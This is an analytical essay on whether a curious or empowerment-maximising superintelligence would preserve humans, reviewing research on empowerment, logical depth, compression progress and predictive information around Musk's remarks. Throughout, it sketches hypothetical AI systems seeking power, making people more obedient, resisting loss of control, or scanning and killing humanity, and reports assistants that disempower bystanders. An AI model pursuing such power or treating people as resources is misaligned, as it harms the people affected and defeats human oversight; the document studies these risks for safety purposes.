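The agent would not necessarily be hostile to everybody. It might look after people who serve it well, as a carpenter looks after tools. But it would value them for what they let it do, and it would always have a reason to make them more obedient.

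### Could curiosity turn into a search for control?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity and seeking control are hard to separate, which would make this question relevant even to the curious AI Musk proposes. They think that a drive to reduce uncertainty can itself make an agent seek power, and that the worry extends to "an AI scientist pursuing scientific truth purely out of intellectual curiosity".

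Their argument concerns AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Like the ideal knowledge-seeking agents, it considers every world that a computer could simulate, but it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. A variant, Self-AIXI, avoids the search through all possible plans by learning to predict its own future actions. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's goal that measures the gap between its current policy and the best possible one. They then derive a relationship that, in words, comes to

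variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between the agent's policy and the best policy

"Variational" here refers to an estimate that is easier to calculate than the true quantity and never exceeds it. The gap between the two shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent ends up maximising empowerment and seeks power both for its own sake and for the reward it can bring.

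The derivation does not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose the agent's true empowerment is 3 bits and the estimate is 2 bits, leaving a gap of 1 bit. When the gap closes, the estimate rises to 3 bits, but the agent has no more control over the world than before. An AIXI agent rewarded only for sitting in a locked cell would stay there, and the gap would still close.

Hayashi and Takahashi also describe a choice between two regions that give the same short-term reward, one offering many actions and the other few. An empowerment-seeking agent prefers the first. That is true, but it assumes the agent already has the drive. They also treat curiosity and the search for control as nearly the same thing, although the two differ in the case of the solved puzzle machine. They state their idealised assumptions, including unlimited computing power, and they ran no experiments.

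Their warning about the curious scientist is plausible anyway, because control is useful for finding things out, a simpler reason that they contrast with their own. Suppose an agent in a locked room can learn 10 bits from the puzzle machine, and the corridor outside has five more machines like it. The key to the door gives access to up to 50 more bits, so an information-seeking agent has a reason to want the key and to resist anyone who tries to take it. Earlier work by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli supports this. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, most possible reward functions favour keeping future choices open. On this account, a curious AI would seek control only as a means to learning, but it might still care how obedient people are.

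### Maximising human control instead

The same formula can also work in people's favour if the actions in it are a human's, as Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). In Isaac Asimov's stories, the three laws require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. A real robot would struggle to follow these laws because it would first have to know what counts as harm. Salge and Polani suggested that it could instead protect three quantities: the human's empowerment, its own, and the influence of the human's actions on what the robot does. Injury, imprisonment and death all reduce the human's empowerment, so the robot would have a reason to prevent them without a definition of harm.

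Under this goal, the robot takes the place of the person with the blocks. If it fetches what people ask for 90% of the time, it gives them 0.53 bits per request. It can nearly double that by becoming fully reliable. The preference for obedience that made a control-seeking agent so unattractive now applies to the robot's own behaviour.

Researchers have since used the idea to build assistants. Most other assistants try to work out what the user wants, which can go badly when they guess wrong. Suppose boxes block all four doors of a room, and the person inside wants to leave by one of them. An assistant that clears one door at random picks the right one a quarter of the time. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment clears all four, so the person can leave by any of them and their empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits.

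In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues trained an assistant in this way to help people land a simulated spacecraft. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues extended the approach to more complicated settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Both methods approximate empowerment, because nobody can calculate it exactly in a large environment. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler substitute. Their assistant, according to Yang and colleagues, maximises the number of choices open to another agent, which it can calculate from that agent's states without considering that agent's actions.

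### What happens to everyone else

These experiments either involved one assistant and one person or treated anyone else as an adversary. Yang and colleagues asked how an assistant affects a bystander, someone it neither serves nor opposes. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The assistant isn't trying to harm the rest of the team, but its goal doesn't account for the flexibility they lose.

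The experiments used simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a point for reaching it and then get a new goal at random. The assistant cannot see either goal. In some versions it has a body and can push or pull boxes, and in others it has no body and can move any box. Boxes can block either person's path. The assistant learns to maximise the user's empowerment, added up over the episode with later steps counting slightly less.

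To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's total with what it would have been under a reference assistant, for example one that acts at random:

disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

A positive result means the trained assistant left the bystander with less control. This happened in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the version.

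Some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Yang and colleagues also prove that if the bystander's losses from extra actions of this kind exceed its gains from everything else, it must lose empowerment overall. Suppose the trained assistant takes five more such actions than the reference, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If everything else raises it by at most 0.6 bits, the net loss is at least 0.4 bits. This is little more than arithmetic, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

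The results give some grounds for optimism. On identical grids, the rate varied widely with the assistant's exact objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable assistant with the right objective could help its user more and harm others less. However, their users and bystanders followed fixed rules and never adapted to the assistant. Real people would complain or move the boxes back if they kept finding them in their way.

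Disempowerment also captures a loss that some older measures of an AI's side effects miss, because those measures are based on whether a state of the world is still reachable. If an assistant carries the bystander to the right square every time, the square is still reachable, but the bystander's own actions no longer affect whether they get there. People who live in comfort under an AI that ignores everything they say would have very little empowerment, so an AI that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to listen to them.

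### Can control stand in for what people want?

The most ambitious version of the idea would make human empowerment a superintelligence's main goal. Jacob Cannell argues for this in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He says that agents with very different goals all benefit from having more options, so an AI that does not know what people want, or will want in future, can serve them best by increasing their ability to get it. The AI also wouldn't need a detailed theory of the human mind, because it could treat people as black boxes and look only at what their actions can bring about.

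Cannell compares human empowerment with other simple goals. An AI that maximised happiness might breed docile, blissful humans of low intelligence, and one that maximised a company's share price might destroy the currency the price is quoted in. A goal of empowering humans would rule out making them docile, and it would also rule out killing them, because dead people have no empowerment. But Cannell expects an AI with this goal to empower itself first, so that it can do more for humanity later. This period would be dangerous because people would have little power to correct the AI if its goal turned out to be slightly wrong.

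Critics doubt that empowerment would hold up under heavy optimisation. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once it is optimised hard. Cannell replies that empowerment is about as resistant to this as any goal could be, because agents pursuing other goals converge on seeking it. He grants that the approximations an AI would have to use in practice might be easier to exploit.

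Even the exact formula has a problem, because a person's empowerment can never exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences available to them. Someone who presses 100 keys on a typewriter with 30 keys has 30¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, the logarithm of which is about 491 bits. Every sequence produces a different page, so the typist already has the maximum empowerment. If those key presses instead controlled the traffic, the power supply and the weather, the figure would still be 491 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment by this formula might treat a typist in a prison cell the same as one who runs a city. The agent with the key has more empowerment than the one without it only if the outcomes that count are places and not marks on paper.

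Designers could specify which outcomes count, such as people's location, health and wealth. But they would then have to decide what matters to people, which the approach was meant to avoid. This objection weakens the proposal but doesn't rule it out, because a rough list of outcomes would be much shorter than a full account of human values.

Another difficulty is that people want to use their options, not just have them. Someone who can still choose among eight careers has 3 bits of empowerment from that choice, and gives them up by choosing. Marriage, promises and children also close off options, so an AI that cared only about empowerment might discourage all of these. A longer time horizon helps in some cases, since a medical degree closes off some careers now and opens others later, but many commitments are worth making even if they open no new options.

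Yang and colleagues calculate "effective" empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave rather than on the best use they could make of their options. Someone who has a free choice of two routes but takes the same one 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and someone who always takes the same one has none. An assistant with this goal could raise its score by making a contented person restless enough to vary their choices.

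### Musk's version of the goal

Musk's remark about freedom of action belongs with these proposals. In Huxiu's account, Musk said that somebody at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico had suggested years earlier that AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, and that he thought this a good goal. People would be as free as possible to do what they want as long as they don't infringe on others. The interview was the first episode of Tablet Studios' podcast God Coded, hosted by Liel Leibovitz and launched on 1 December 2026, according to Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026).

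That condition deals with some, but not all, of the conflicts that Yang and colleagues studied. The assistant that books every meeting room breaks no obvious rule, and its manager is using a freedom that everyone on the team has.

The phrase "as a whole" is also ambiguous about how to combine different people's empowerment. Suppose an AI can either give two people 10 bits of empowerment each, or give one of them 25 bits and the other none. The total is higher in the unequal case. Counting in bits somewhat favours people with few options, because going from one option to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. But it doesn't prevent extreme inequality if control is easier to give to some people than to others. A total also rises with the number of people, so the AI might prefer a large population with few options each to a smaller one with many. Designers could give extra weight to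 whoever has least, but the formula doesn't determine how much.

The goal also has to refer specifically to humans. If an AI maximised the freedom of action of agents in general, a program that acted a million times as fast as a person could count for as much as a million people. In the same interview, Musk predicted that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, which would leave humans with a negligible share of the total freedom of action.

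An interest in what is true or surprising gives an AI no reason to single out one species in this way. Musk seems to recognise that somebody has to make that choice. He recalled that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for saying that the future must contain humans and not only machine consciousness. He also said people should hold on to values such as freedom of action, thought and speech, and find a way to instil them in AI. Curiosity could help an AI with his goal find out what people can do and what stands in their way, but the AI would care about the answer only because its designers had put humans into the goal.

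## What could interest such an agent more than humans do?

By almost every measure of interest researchers have defined, something scores higher than a human being. An AI that ignores static might still prefer a machine that encrypts zeros, a new kind of robot or a handful of moon dust, depending on what it seeks. But an agent that seeks to learn also seeks variety, so humans might be worth keeping around even if they don't score highest.

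### Measures that score noise low

Alexander's objection relied on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence. This length is greatest for noise. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out that entropy has the same flaw. They want a measure that is low for both simple and random objects, and high only for interesting objects in between.

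The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program can print a million zeros almost at once. The program for a million coin flips is long because it contains the whole list, but it runs quickly because it only copies the list out. The program for the first million digits of pi is short but takes longer to run because it has to calculate the digits. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) treats an object's shortest program as its most plausible explanation, so the running time is the number of steps in its most plausible history. Living things should be very deep, because a short program could hardly produce a genome without going through something like evolution.

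Sophistication, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the first part of a two-part description of an object. The first part describes a set of similar objects, and the second picks out one member of the set. Take a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten. The full description needs about 470,000 bits, but nearly all of them go into the second part. The first part, "a million tosses with 900,000 heads", takes only a few dozen bits. Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in the 1990s, is similarly the length of a short description of an object's regularities, without its random details.

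Aaronson and colleagues show that organisms probably have low sophistication. Suppose a short program makes random choices and prints the result. "A typical output of this program" is then a short description of a set that contains the result, so the result almost always has low sophistication. If the universe started in a simple state and follows simple laws with some chance events, then a forest or a person is also a typical output of a short program. Effective complexity has the same problem unless somebody decides which regularities count.

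| Measure | Blank screen | Static | Living organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or Kolmogorov complexity | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | High |
| Sophistication | Low | Low | Probably low |
| Effective complexity | Low | Low | High, if the right regularities count |

Logical depth looks like the most promising of these for humans. It even gives an AI a reason not to destroy life, because Bennett proved that no fast process can reliably turn shallow objects into deep ones, a result he calls the slow growth law. Bennett (1994) gives the example of a bottle of sterile nutrient, which will not turn into bacteria by itself in any reasonable time.

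However, copying a deep object adds little depth. A single bacterium adds much depth to the bottle, but the billions that grow from it add very little. Bennett also notes that one DNA molecule contains evidence of a long evolutionary history. An AI that valued depth might therefore be nearly as satisfied with a freezer full of samples as with a living planet. People's languages and memories would add something that isn't in their DNA, but a good recording could preserve those too.

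### Stirring cream into coffee

Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate logical depth or sophistication, so Aaronson and colleagues used a simpler measure called apparent complexity, which is the entropy that remains after blurring an object to remove its random details. They tested it on a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped the contents of two neighbouring cells, one with cream and one with coffee.

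The researchers estimated the entropy by compressing a picture of the grid with gzip and noting the file size. They estimated the complexity by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it, rounding this to "coffee", "cream" or "mixed", and compressing the result.

The entropy kept rising as the liquids mixed. The complexity rose while the boundary between them grew more tangled and fell again as the mixture became uniform. In a cup twice as wide, the peak entropy was about four times as high, but the peak complexity only about twice as high. (A second version of the cup, in which cream particles moved independently of each other, showed a similar rise and fall. But the researchers proved that its complexity never really becomes large, so the rounding had probably exaggerated it.)

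Aaronson and colleagues see the same pattern in the universe, which began as smooth, hot plasma, now contains planets and galaxies, and will probably end as a thin, even scatter of particles. An AI that valued apparent complexity would want the universe to stay in its middle stage, which is better for people than wanting static.

But random noise can have more apparent complexity than partly mixed coffee, because blurring removes only details smaller than the blur. Suppose a screen of 10,000 pixels shows random black and white squares of 5 by 5 pixels, and the blur averages over 3 by 3. The centre of every square survives, so the blurred picture still contains 400 random bits. That number grows with the area of the screen, whereas the complexity of the coffee grew only with the width of the cup. An AI that maximised apparent complexity would therefore still end up watching static, but with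 larger squares.

A designer could choose a blur that favours people. Aaronson and colleagues similarly worry that a blur matched to the human eye might mostly measure quirks of human vision.

### Depth relative to human history

A writer on the forum LessWrong tried to use logical depth to give an AI a lasting stake in humanity. *Proposal* asks what an all-powerful machine should maximise, and suggests

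f = D(u/h) / D(u)

Here u is a description of the universe and h is a description of humanity so far. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is the depth that remains for someone who already has h. The author hoped the machine would continue the computation that human history began, including moral and cultural progress.

The formula does nearly the opposite. Suppose a future takes 100 units of computation to produce from scratch, but only 60 with a description of humanity to start from. Then f is 0.6. A future with no trace of humanity takes 100 units either way, so f is 1, the highest possible score. The author noticed in the discussion that the formula was wrong, and replaced it in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* with

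g = D(u) − D(u/h)

which gives the first future 40 points and the second none.

Readers found plenty of ways to score well on one version or the other without improving anyone's life. The AI could replace brains with machines for solving logic puzzles, or make people work as parts of a giant computer. One reader suggested that people might think hardest when they are in pain, in which case the AI would torture them. Another thought the new formula would make the AI scramble the description of humanity over and over with a cryptographic function and fill the universe with the output. The author replied that repeating the same output everywhere would not add depth, and argued that the AI would have reason to preserve free choices because they are among the most computationally complex things people do.

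A reader discussing the first formula asked why the AI wouldn't scan everyone's brain, store the data somewhere safe and kill everyone. This is the objection that best fits the second formula. Suppose the description of humanity has a depth of 40, and a living civilisation adds another 60 units of computation. If depths add up, D(u) is 100 and D(u/h) is 60, so g is 40. If the universe contains only a hard disk with the description on it, D(u) is 40 and D(u/h) is about 0, so g is also 40, and nothing people do after the scan raises it.

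In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal base a system of ethics on preserving, increasing and promoting organised complexity, which they measure by logical depth. They apply the system to non-living things too, so an AI that adopted it would not necessarily put people first.

### A box that reveals its own key

Schmidhuber's compression progress is a more natural goal for a curious AI, since it rewards discovering patterns instead of merely having complex things around. He recommended it as a goal for AI at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, in 2009, because he thought it would lead the AI to do science and make art. During the questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, described something that would satisfy the goal far better. It was a box that encrypts simple data and later reveals the key:

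1. The box chooses a random key, say 256 bits long.
2. It encrypts a gigabyte of zeros with the key and shows the agent the result. The data looks like static, so the agent's compressor needs about 8 billion bits to store it.
3. The box reveals the key. The compressor can now replace the data with the key, a short decryption program and a note that the original was a gigabyte of zeros.

The agent saves nearly 8 billion bits and gets a reward of that size. A person's words carry about 15 bits a second, so someone who talks for just under two hours a day produces about 100,000 bits a day. Even if the agent could compress every word to nothing, it would need 80,000 days of conversation, or more than two centuries, to get the same reward as it got from the box.

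A single laptop can encrypt about a gigabyte per second, and at that rate it would bring the agent almost as much reward as everything eight billion people say. The agent would learn nothing worth knowing from the encrypted data, whereas compressing speech takes understanding. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that compressing text perfectly would be as difficult as passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

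The encrypted data, like static generated from a secret seed, looks random only to an agent with limited computing power. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. A compressor with unlimited time would find the key by itself, so it would gain nothing when the box revealed it.

More recent work on compression progress doesn't remove the problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, say that a new object is most interesting when it makes old data easier to describe, or when old data make it easier to describe. The key fits the first case, because it is 256 random bits by itself but lets the agent compress a gigabyte it had already stored.

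Herrmann and Schmidhuber also want agents to predict where they will make progress next. In an idealised setting, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each extra bit of model complexity that the agent explores without finding one. An agent using this rule would soon give up on a box that took years to reveal its key. But a box that revealed a new key every second would always have produced a breakthrough very recently. The agent would rank that box among the most promising things to watch, unless it used its knowledge of how the box works to correct the prediction.

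Other kinds of curiosity respond to the box quite differently.

| What the agent seeks | One encrypted gigabyte, then the key | One day of a person's talk |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | About 8 billion bits | About 100,000 bits |
| Compression progress, with limited computing power | About 8 billion bits | At most about 100,000 bits |
| Information gain, for an ideal agent that knows how the box works | At most 256 bits | Up to about 100,000 bits |
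| Empowerment | 0 bits, if the box runs by itself | Depends on how reliably the person responds |

An agent that seeks surprise likes the encrypted data, but it would like ordinary static just as much and has no use for the key. The ideal information-seeking agent knows everything about the box except the key, so it can gain at most 256 bits from it, as much as it gets from a person in about 17 seconds. A new key would bring another 256 bits, but the agent could gain just as much by reading random numbers from a book, with no encryption involved.

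An agent that seeks learning progress in its predictions falls somewhere in between. If it can work out how to use the key, its prediction error on the rest of the data drops sharply, and a box with a new key every minute could hold its interest. But an ordinary neural network would probably never learn to decrypt the data, so it would treat the box as random noise.

The encrypted box is therefore a serious objection to Schmidhuber's goal, but not to curiosity in general. A designer might also try to repair the goal by not rewarding the agent for finding patterns it has hidden from itself. The agent would then have to recognise those patterns, including any it had persuaded somebody else to hide.

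### The general argument against relying on humans

Yudkowsky has since made a broader case with Nate Soares in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that values symmetry. One could argue that such an AI would want to keep humans, because humans are fairly symmetrical and make car wheels, which are even more symmetrical.

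Yudkowsky and Soares object that the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical, or into factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently. Even if its idea of symmetry favoured the human body, it wouldn't need the people alive now, because it could clone the most symmetrical one or engineer better ones. It also wouldn't have to let any of them live as they liked. Farmers have found no better source of eggs than chickens, but they have bred chickens that lay faster, and many keep them in terrible conditions because it is cheap.

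They say the same reasoning applies to an AI that values truth or beauty, but people find this harder to notice because those words sound nicer. On their view, an AI will keep people alive and well only if it cares about them at least a little for their own sake.

The argument is convincing for anything that can be produced in bulk, such as eggs or symmetrical objects, because the millionth egg is as useful to a farmer as the first. It is weaker for learning, because a second copy of a fact teaches an agent nothing. A learning-driven AI would learn less and less from its best source and move on to others, so it has no reason to fill the universe with one thing. It could want humans as one source among many, if they still offer something it can't get more easily elsewhere.

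### Robots that are not all the same

Musk relied on this need for variety in the February 2026 interview, when Patel asked why an AI wouldn't prefer robots and doubted that humans are as interesting "as the thing it could turn us into". Musk answered that intelligence needs scope as well as scale. He said that many copies of the same robot are dull, and that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra ones. He added that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how humanity develops.

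Patel replied that the AI could make a million varieties of robots and give them their own star systems, while humans stayed on Earth. Musk didn't dispute that. He went on to say that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection more bluntly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He thinks Musk has to consider what would interest the AI most, rather than only comparing people with trivial alternatives such as rocks. If identical robots bore the AI, for example, it can make them differ from each other. Mowshowitz also doubts that people would enjoy their lives if an AI redesigned humanity to be as interesting to it as possible.

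Varied robots would be easy to design, since 100 yes-or-no choices allow about 10³⁰ possible robots. But an agent that understood the effect of each choice would soon find most of them predictable. To stay interesting, the robots would need features that take time to work out, such as different ways of thinking or long individual histories. A superintelligence could presumably build robots like that, so Musk's point about identical copies doesn't show that humans would interest it most. His point that it would gain little by removing humans still holds, but whether that is reason enough to keep them depends on the resources they would require.

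Mowshowitz adds that an AI that wanted to know where humanity is going would find the question easiest to answer if humanity went nowhere. This would be a danger with an AI that wanted no open questions left, like the one Alexander imagined destroying the solar system, but not with one rewarded for learning.

Even rocks may interest such an agent more than Musk thinks. He estimates in the interview that moon dust is about a fifth silicon. Natural silicon contains three isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, in essentially random order. That order carries about 0.47 bits per atom, or about 10²² bits in a gram. Eight billion people talking at the rate above would need more than 30,000 years to produce as much information. An information-seeking agent whose hypotheses covered the position of every atom would count all of this as knowledge, just as it would the digits in a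 random-number book. Examining the atoms one by one would be slow, but such an agent would find people's words no more valuable than the information in their atoms.

### Mathematics, other AIs and artificial worlds

Most people would say that the order of atoms in a rock isn't worth learning because it doesn't help with anything else. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that leaves out such random details and takes account of the learner's limited computing power. For a given set of data and a time limit, they look for the program that minimises

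length of the program + bits needed for whatever it cannot predict

The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure there is to learn. The remaining bits are the part that looks random to a learner with that much time. Static has almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns every picture the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for the output of a secure random-number generator, although someone with the key could reproduce all of it. The encrypted gigabyte would therefore have almost no epiplexity either. Revealing the key wouldn't raise its epiplexity much, because the program that explains the data would still be short.

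Some of the best evidence that people are an unusually rich source for a machine to learn from comes from a comparison by Finzi and colleagues. They trained neural networks on equal amounts of web text, chess games and small photographs to estimate the epiplexity of each. Text had the most structure and the photographs had the least, with over 99% of the information in the photographs being random. However, the comparison covered only a few kinds of data, and people had also played the chess games. It didn't include anything that an AI had designed to be as interesting as possible.

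Very simple rules can produce a lot to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. They learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively noise to them. On rule 54 they kept improving with more training. An AI looking for entertainment could search larger families of rules for ones that behave like rule 54, and build artificial ecosystems on them.

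In one respect, people may hold an AI's interest better than these artificial worlds. When the researchers gave a model enough computing power to apply rule 54 one step at a time, it apparently found the simple rule behind the patterns, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. A similar drop could happen with any world that an AI built from a short program. Humans presumably also obey simple physical laws, but using those laws to predict what someone will say next would take vastly more computation than updating a row of cells.

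Games could also give the agent things to learn without people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from playing against itself, without any human games. The rules fit into a small program, yet Finzi and colleagues note that the trained network needs megabytes to store what it has learned. An opponent that improves along with the agent also never becomes too easy. Other AIs could be such opponents in many activities besides chess, and they could talk much faster than people. One that spoke a thousand times as fast as a human could deliver 15,000 bits a second. The agent could predict much of what a copy of itself would say, so it would do better with AIs that were trained differently.

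Mathematics might be the strongest competitor to humans for such an agent's interest. It has no end, since no computer program can settle every question about whole numbers, and studying it takes only computing power. But an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from a proof, because it would already know every theorem that follows from its axioms. A real AI would have to work the proofs out, and could learn from them for as long as it kept finding useful patterns.

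An AI might still rank people first if it had learned human tastes. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a method called OMNI, in which a language model uses what it has learned from human writing to judge which tasks are interesting. They report that it works in practice but doubt that it would work for a very different kind of mind, because something that teaches a person may not teach a machine anything. An AI that started with human tastes might therefore abandon them once it could measure its own progress.

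## Would the interest last, and would it keep people alive and free?

An agent that seeks to learn could probably keep learning from people for a very long time, though more slowly each year. Its interest would not necessarily keep them alive, because it might learn nearly as much from recordings or simulations. That interest would protect their freedom even less, because the agent could often learn more by experimenting on people than by watching them. The best counterargument is that nobody can bring humanity back, so an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want to find out has a reason to be careful.

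### How much the past tells about the future

How long a source can interest a learner depends on how much it still has to teach. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure this with predictive information, the number of bits that a source's past gives about its future:

predictive information = entropy of the past + entropy of the future − entropy of both together

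Two consecutive hours of static have an entropy of 900 million bits each and 1.8 billion bits together, so the predictive information is zero, however long the agent watches. A lamp that repeats a known cycle of eight steps has 3 bits of predictive information, because an agent that knows the lamp's current step can predict every later one.

Many sources have fixed properties that the agent doesn't know at first, such as the bias of a coin. If K numbers describe these properties completely, the predictive information after N observations is about

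(K/2) × log₂ N

so each doubling of the observation time adds half a bit per unknown number. If no finite list of numbers describes the source, the predictive information can grow faster, as a power law A × Nᵇ, where A is a constant and b lies between 0 and 1.

Bialek and his colleagues illustrated the difference with three rows of a billion simulated magnets, each pointing up or down. In the first row, neighbouring magnets influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, the strength changed every 400,000 magnets, so there was a number to learn. In the third, distant magnets also influenced each other, and the weaker influences showed up only over long stretches. The total entropy looked much the same in all three rows. But when the researchers subtracted the part proportional to length, the remainder stayed constant for the fixed strength, grew logarithmically for the changing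 strength, and grew as a power law for the long-range influences.

Even in the richest case, predictive information grows more slowly than the number of observations, so the share of the data that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns, and they add in a footnote that a senior colleague took it as an argument for changing fields before becoming too expert. A curious AI might likewise decide to stop studying people and move on to something else.

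### What kind of source are people?

The best evidence about people comes from their language. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed Shannon's guessing game and concluded that predictive information in English grows roughly as the square root of the text's length. That would put language in the richest class, but Hilberg's data covered only passages of up to about 100 characters.

Later estimates support the power law with a larger exponent. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, reports an exponent of about 0.8 from a compression program. The exponent is similar across very different languages, with alphabetic or ideographic scripts, in collections of about a billion words. However, according to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), one common compression method gives a rough power law even for a source with only a few unknown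 numbers, so it cannot distinguish such sources from true power-law sources. A different method can, and it classifies language as a power-law source.

Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Scheibner and colleagues found weak statistical links between characters thousands of places apart in web text. With enough context, the models also predicted a growing share of the words with near certainty. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast a model's surprise approaches its lowest possible value as the context gets longer. On its figures, halving the remaining gap to that value takes about 14 times as much context for Wikipedia articles and about 8 times as much for a collection of children's stories.

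But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories. A machine trained on human writing can evidently produce text with the same kind of long-range structure, so a power law doesn't prove that the source is human.

Dębowski gives an even simpler counterexample, the Santa Fe process, which uses an endless table of coin flips. Each statement in the text names a position in the table and reports the result there, as in "number 12 is heads". Some positions come up often and others rarely, with the same lopsided distribution as words. A statement reveals a new coin flip, worth one bit, only the first time its position appears. The predictive information then follows a power law, although the table contains only random facts. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, shows that randomly generated grammars can also account for the slow fall in surprise as context grows.

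The evidence suggests that the agent would take a very long time to run out of things to learn from people, but some of what it learned might be trivia, like the digits in RAND's book of random numbers.

### How fast the interest would fade

The learner's reward per day is the slope of the predictive information. This slope is proportional to 1/N for a source with K unknown numbers and to N^(b−1) for a power law. The table compares the two rates, taking the rate after one day as 100%.

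| Time spent watching | Finite number of unknowns | Power law, b = 0.5 | Power law, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 days | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 10,000 days (27 years) | 0.01% | 1% | 16% |
| 1 million days (2,700 years) | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 6% |

If language is typical of people and Dębowski's exponent holds, an agent that had watched people for 27 years would still learn at about a sixth of its original rate. The last row is guesswork, because a billion words is only about 13 years of nonstop talk. Those words also came from many authors, and a single person would probably become predictable sooner.

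Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose their fascination with life once they understand it. The table also shows interest declining, but if people really are a power-law source, the AI may never finish understanding them. It would still leave if it could learn more from something else. Suppose the AI could learn from another source at a steady 20% of the rate at which it learned from people on the first day. With an exponent of 0.8, it would switch after 3,125 days, or about eight and a half years.

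Much human behaviour may also stay unpredictable forever. Suppose 10 of the 15 bits a second in someone's words would still surprise an observer who had learned everything there was to learn about that person. An agent that values learning would value those 10 bits no more than static. Many people would say spontaneity is part of what makes others interesting, but this agent values only the part it can eventually learn to predict.

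These calculations assume that the source doesn't change, but humanity does. In the row of magnets whose strength changed every 400,000 places, each change added a new number to learn, worth roughly 9 bits, and this could go on forever. New generations, inventions and languages might renew an agent's interest in the same way. This supports Musk's later argument that the AI would want to see how humanity develops. But much of what the agent learned about earlier generations would also apply to the next one, so each new person might offer only what sets them apart from everyone before.

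### What living people would have to offer

The agents in the experiments simply looked elsewhere when they lost interest, but a powerful AI might want the space, energy and materials that people use. If it cared only about learning, it would keep them when

what living people teach − what records of them would teach > what the same resources would teach elsewhere

If a disk held nearly everything people could teach the AI, it would have little reason to keep them alive, even if they were the best source of novelty in the universe. It could keep the records and also take the resources people use.

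Suppose the AI has recorded humanity for 30 years and is deciding whether to watch for another 30. If people have a finite number of unknowns to learn, the extra years add only half a bit per unknown. If the amount learned instead grows as a power law with an exponent of 0.8, the extra years add 74% to it (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The evidence from language therefore gives the AI a reason to want more than a recording, at least while the alternatives are worse.

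If we treat everything humanity says as one long text, the same comparison gives a rough idea of how many people the AI would want. If the list of unknowns is finite, an AI that kept 1% of the speakers would lose only about 3.3 bits per unknown number. With the power law, it would learn only about 2.5% of what it could have learned from everyone. So a small colony would be enough unless people are a rich source, in which case the AI would have more reason to keep a large population.

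### How much it would cost to leave Earth alone

Musk's main argument in reply to Patel was that an AI that removed humanity would gain very few extra robots or solar cells and lose unique information. Earlier in the conversation, he described mining silicon on the Moon and launching solar-powered AI satellites from there, because he saw no way to launch enough from Earth. If an AI grows mainly in space, people hardly obstruct its growth.

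Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. An AI that collected all the rest would gain only 0.00000005% more energy by taking Earth's share too, so even a slight interest in people could be enough for it to leave them alone.

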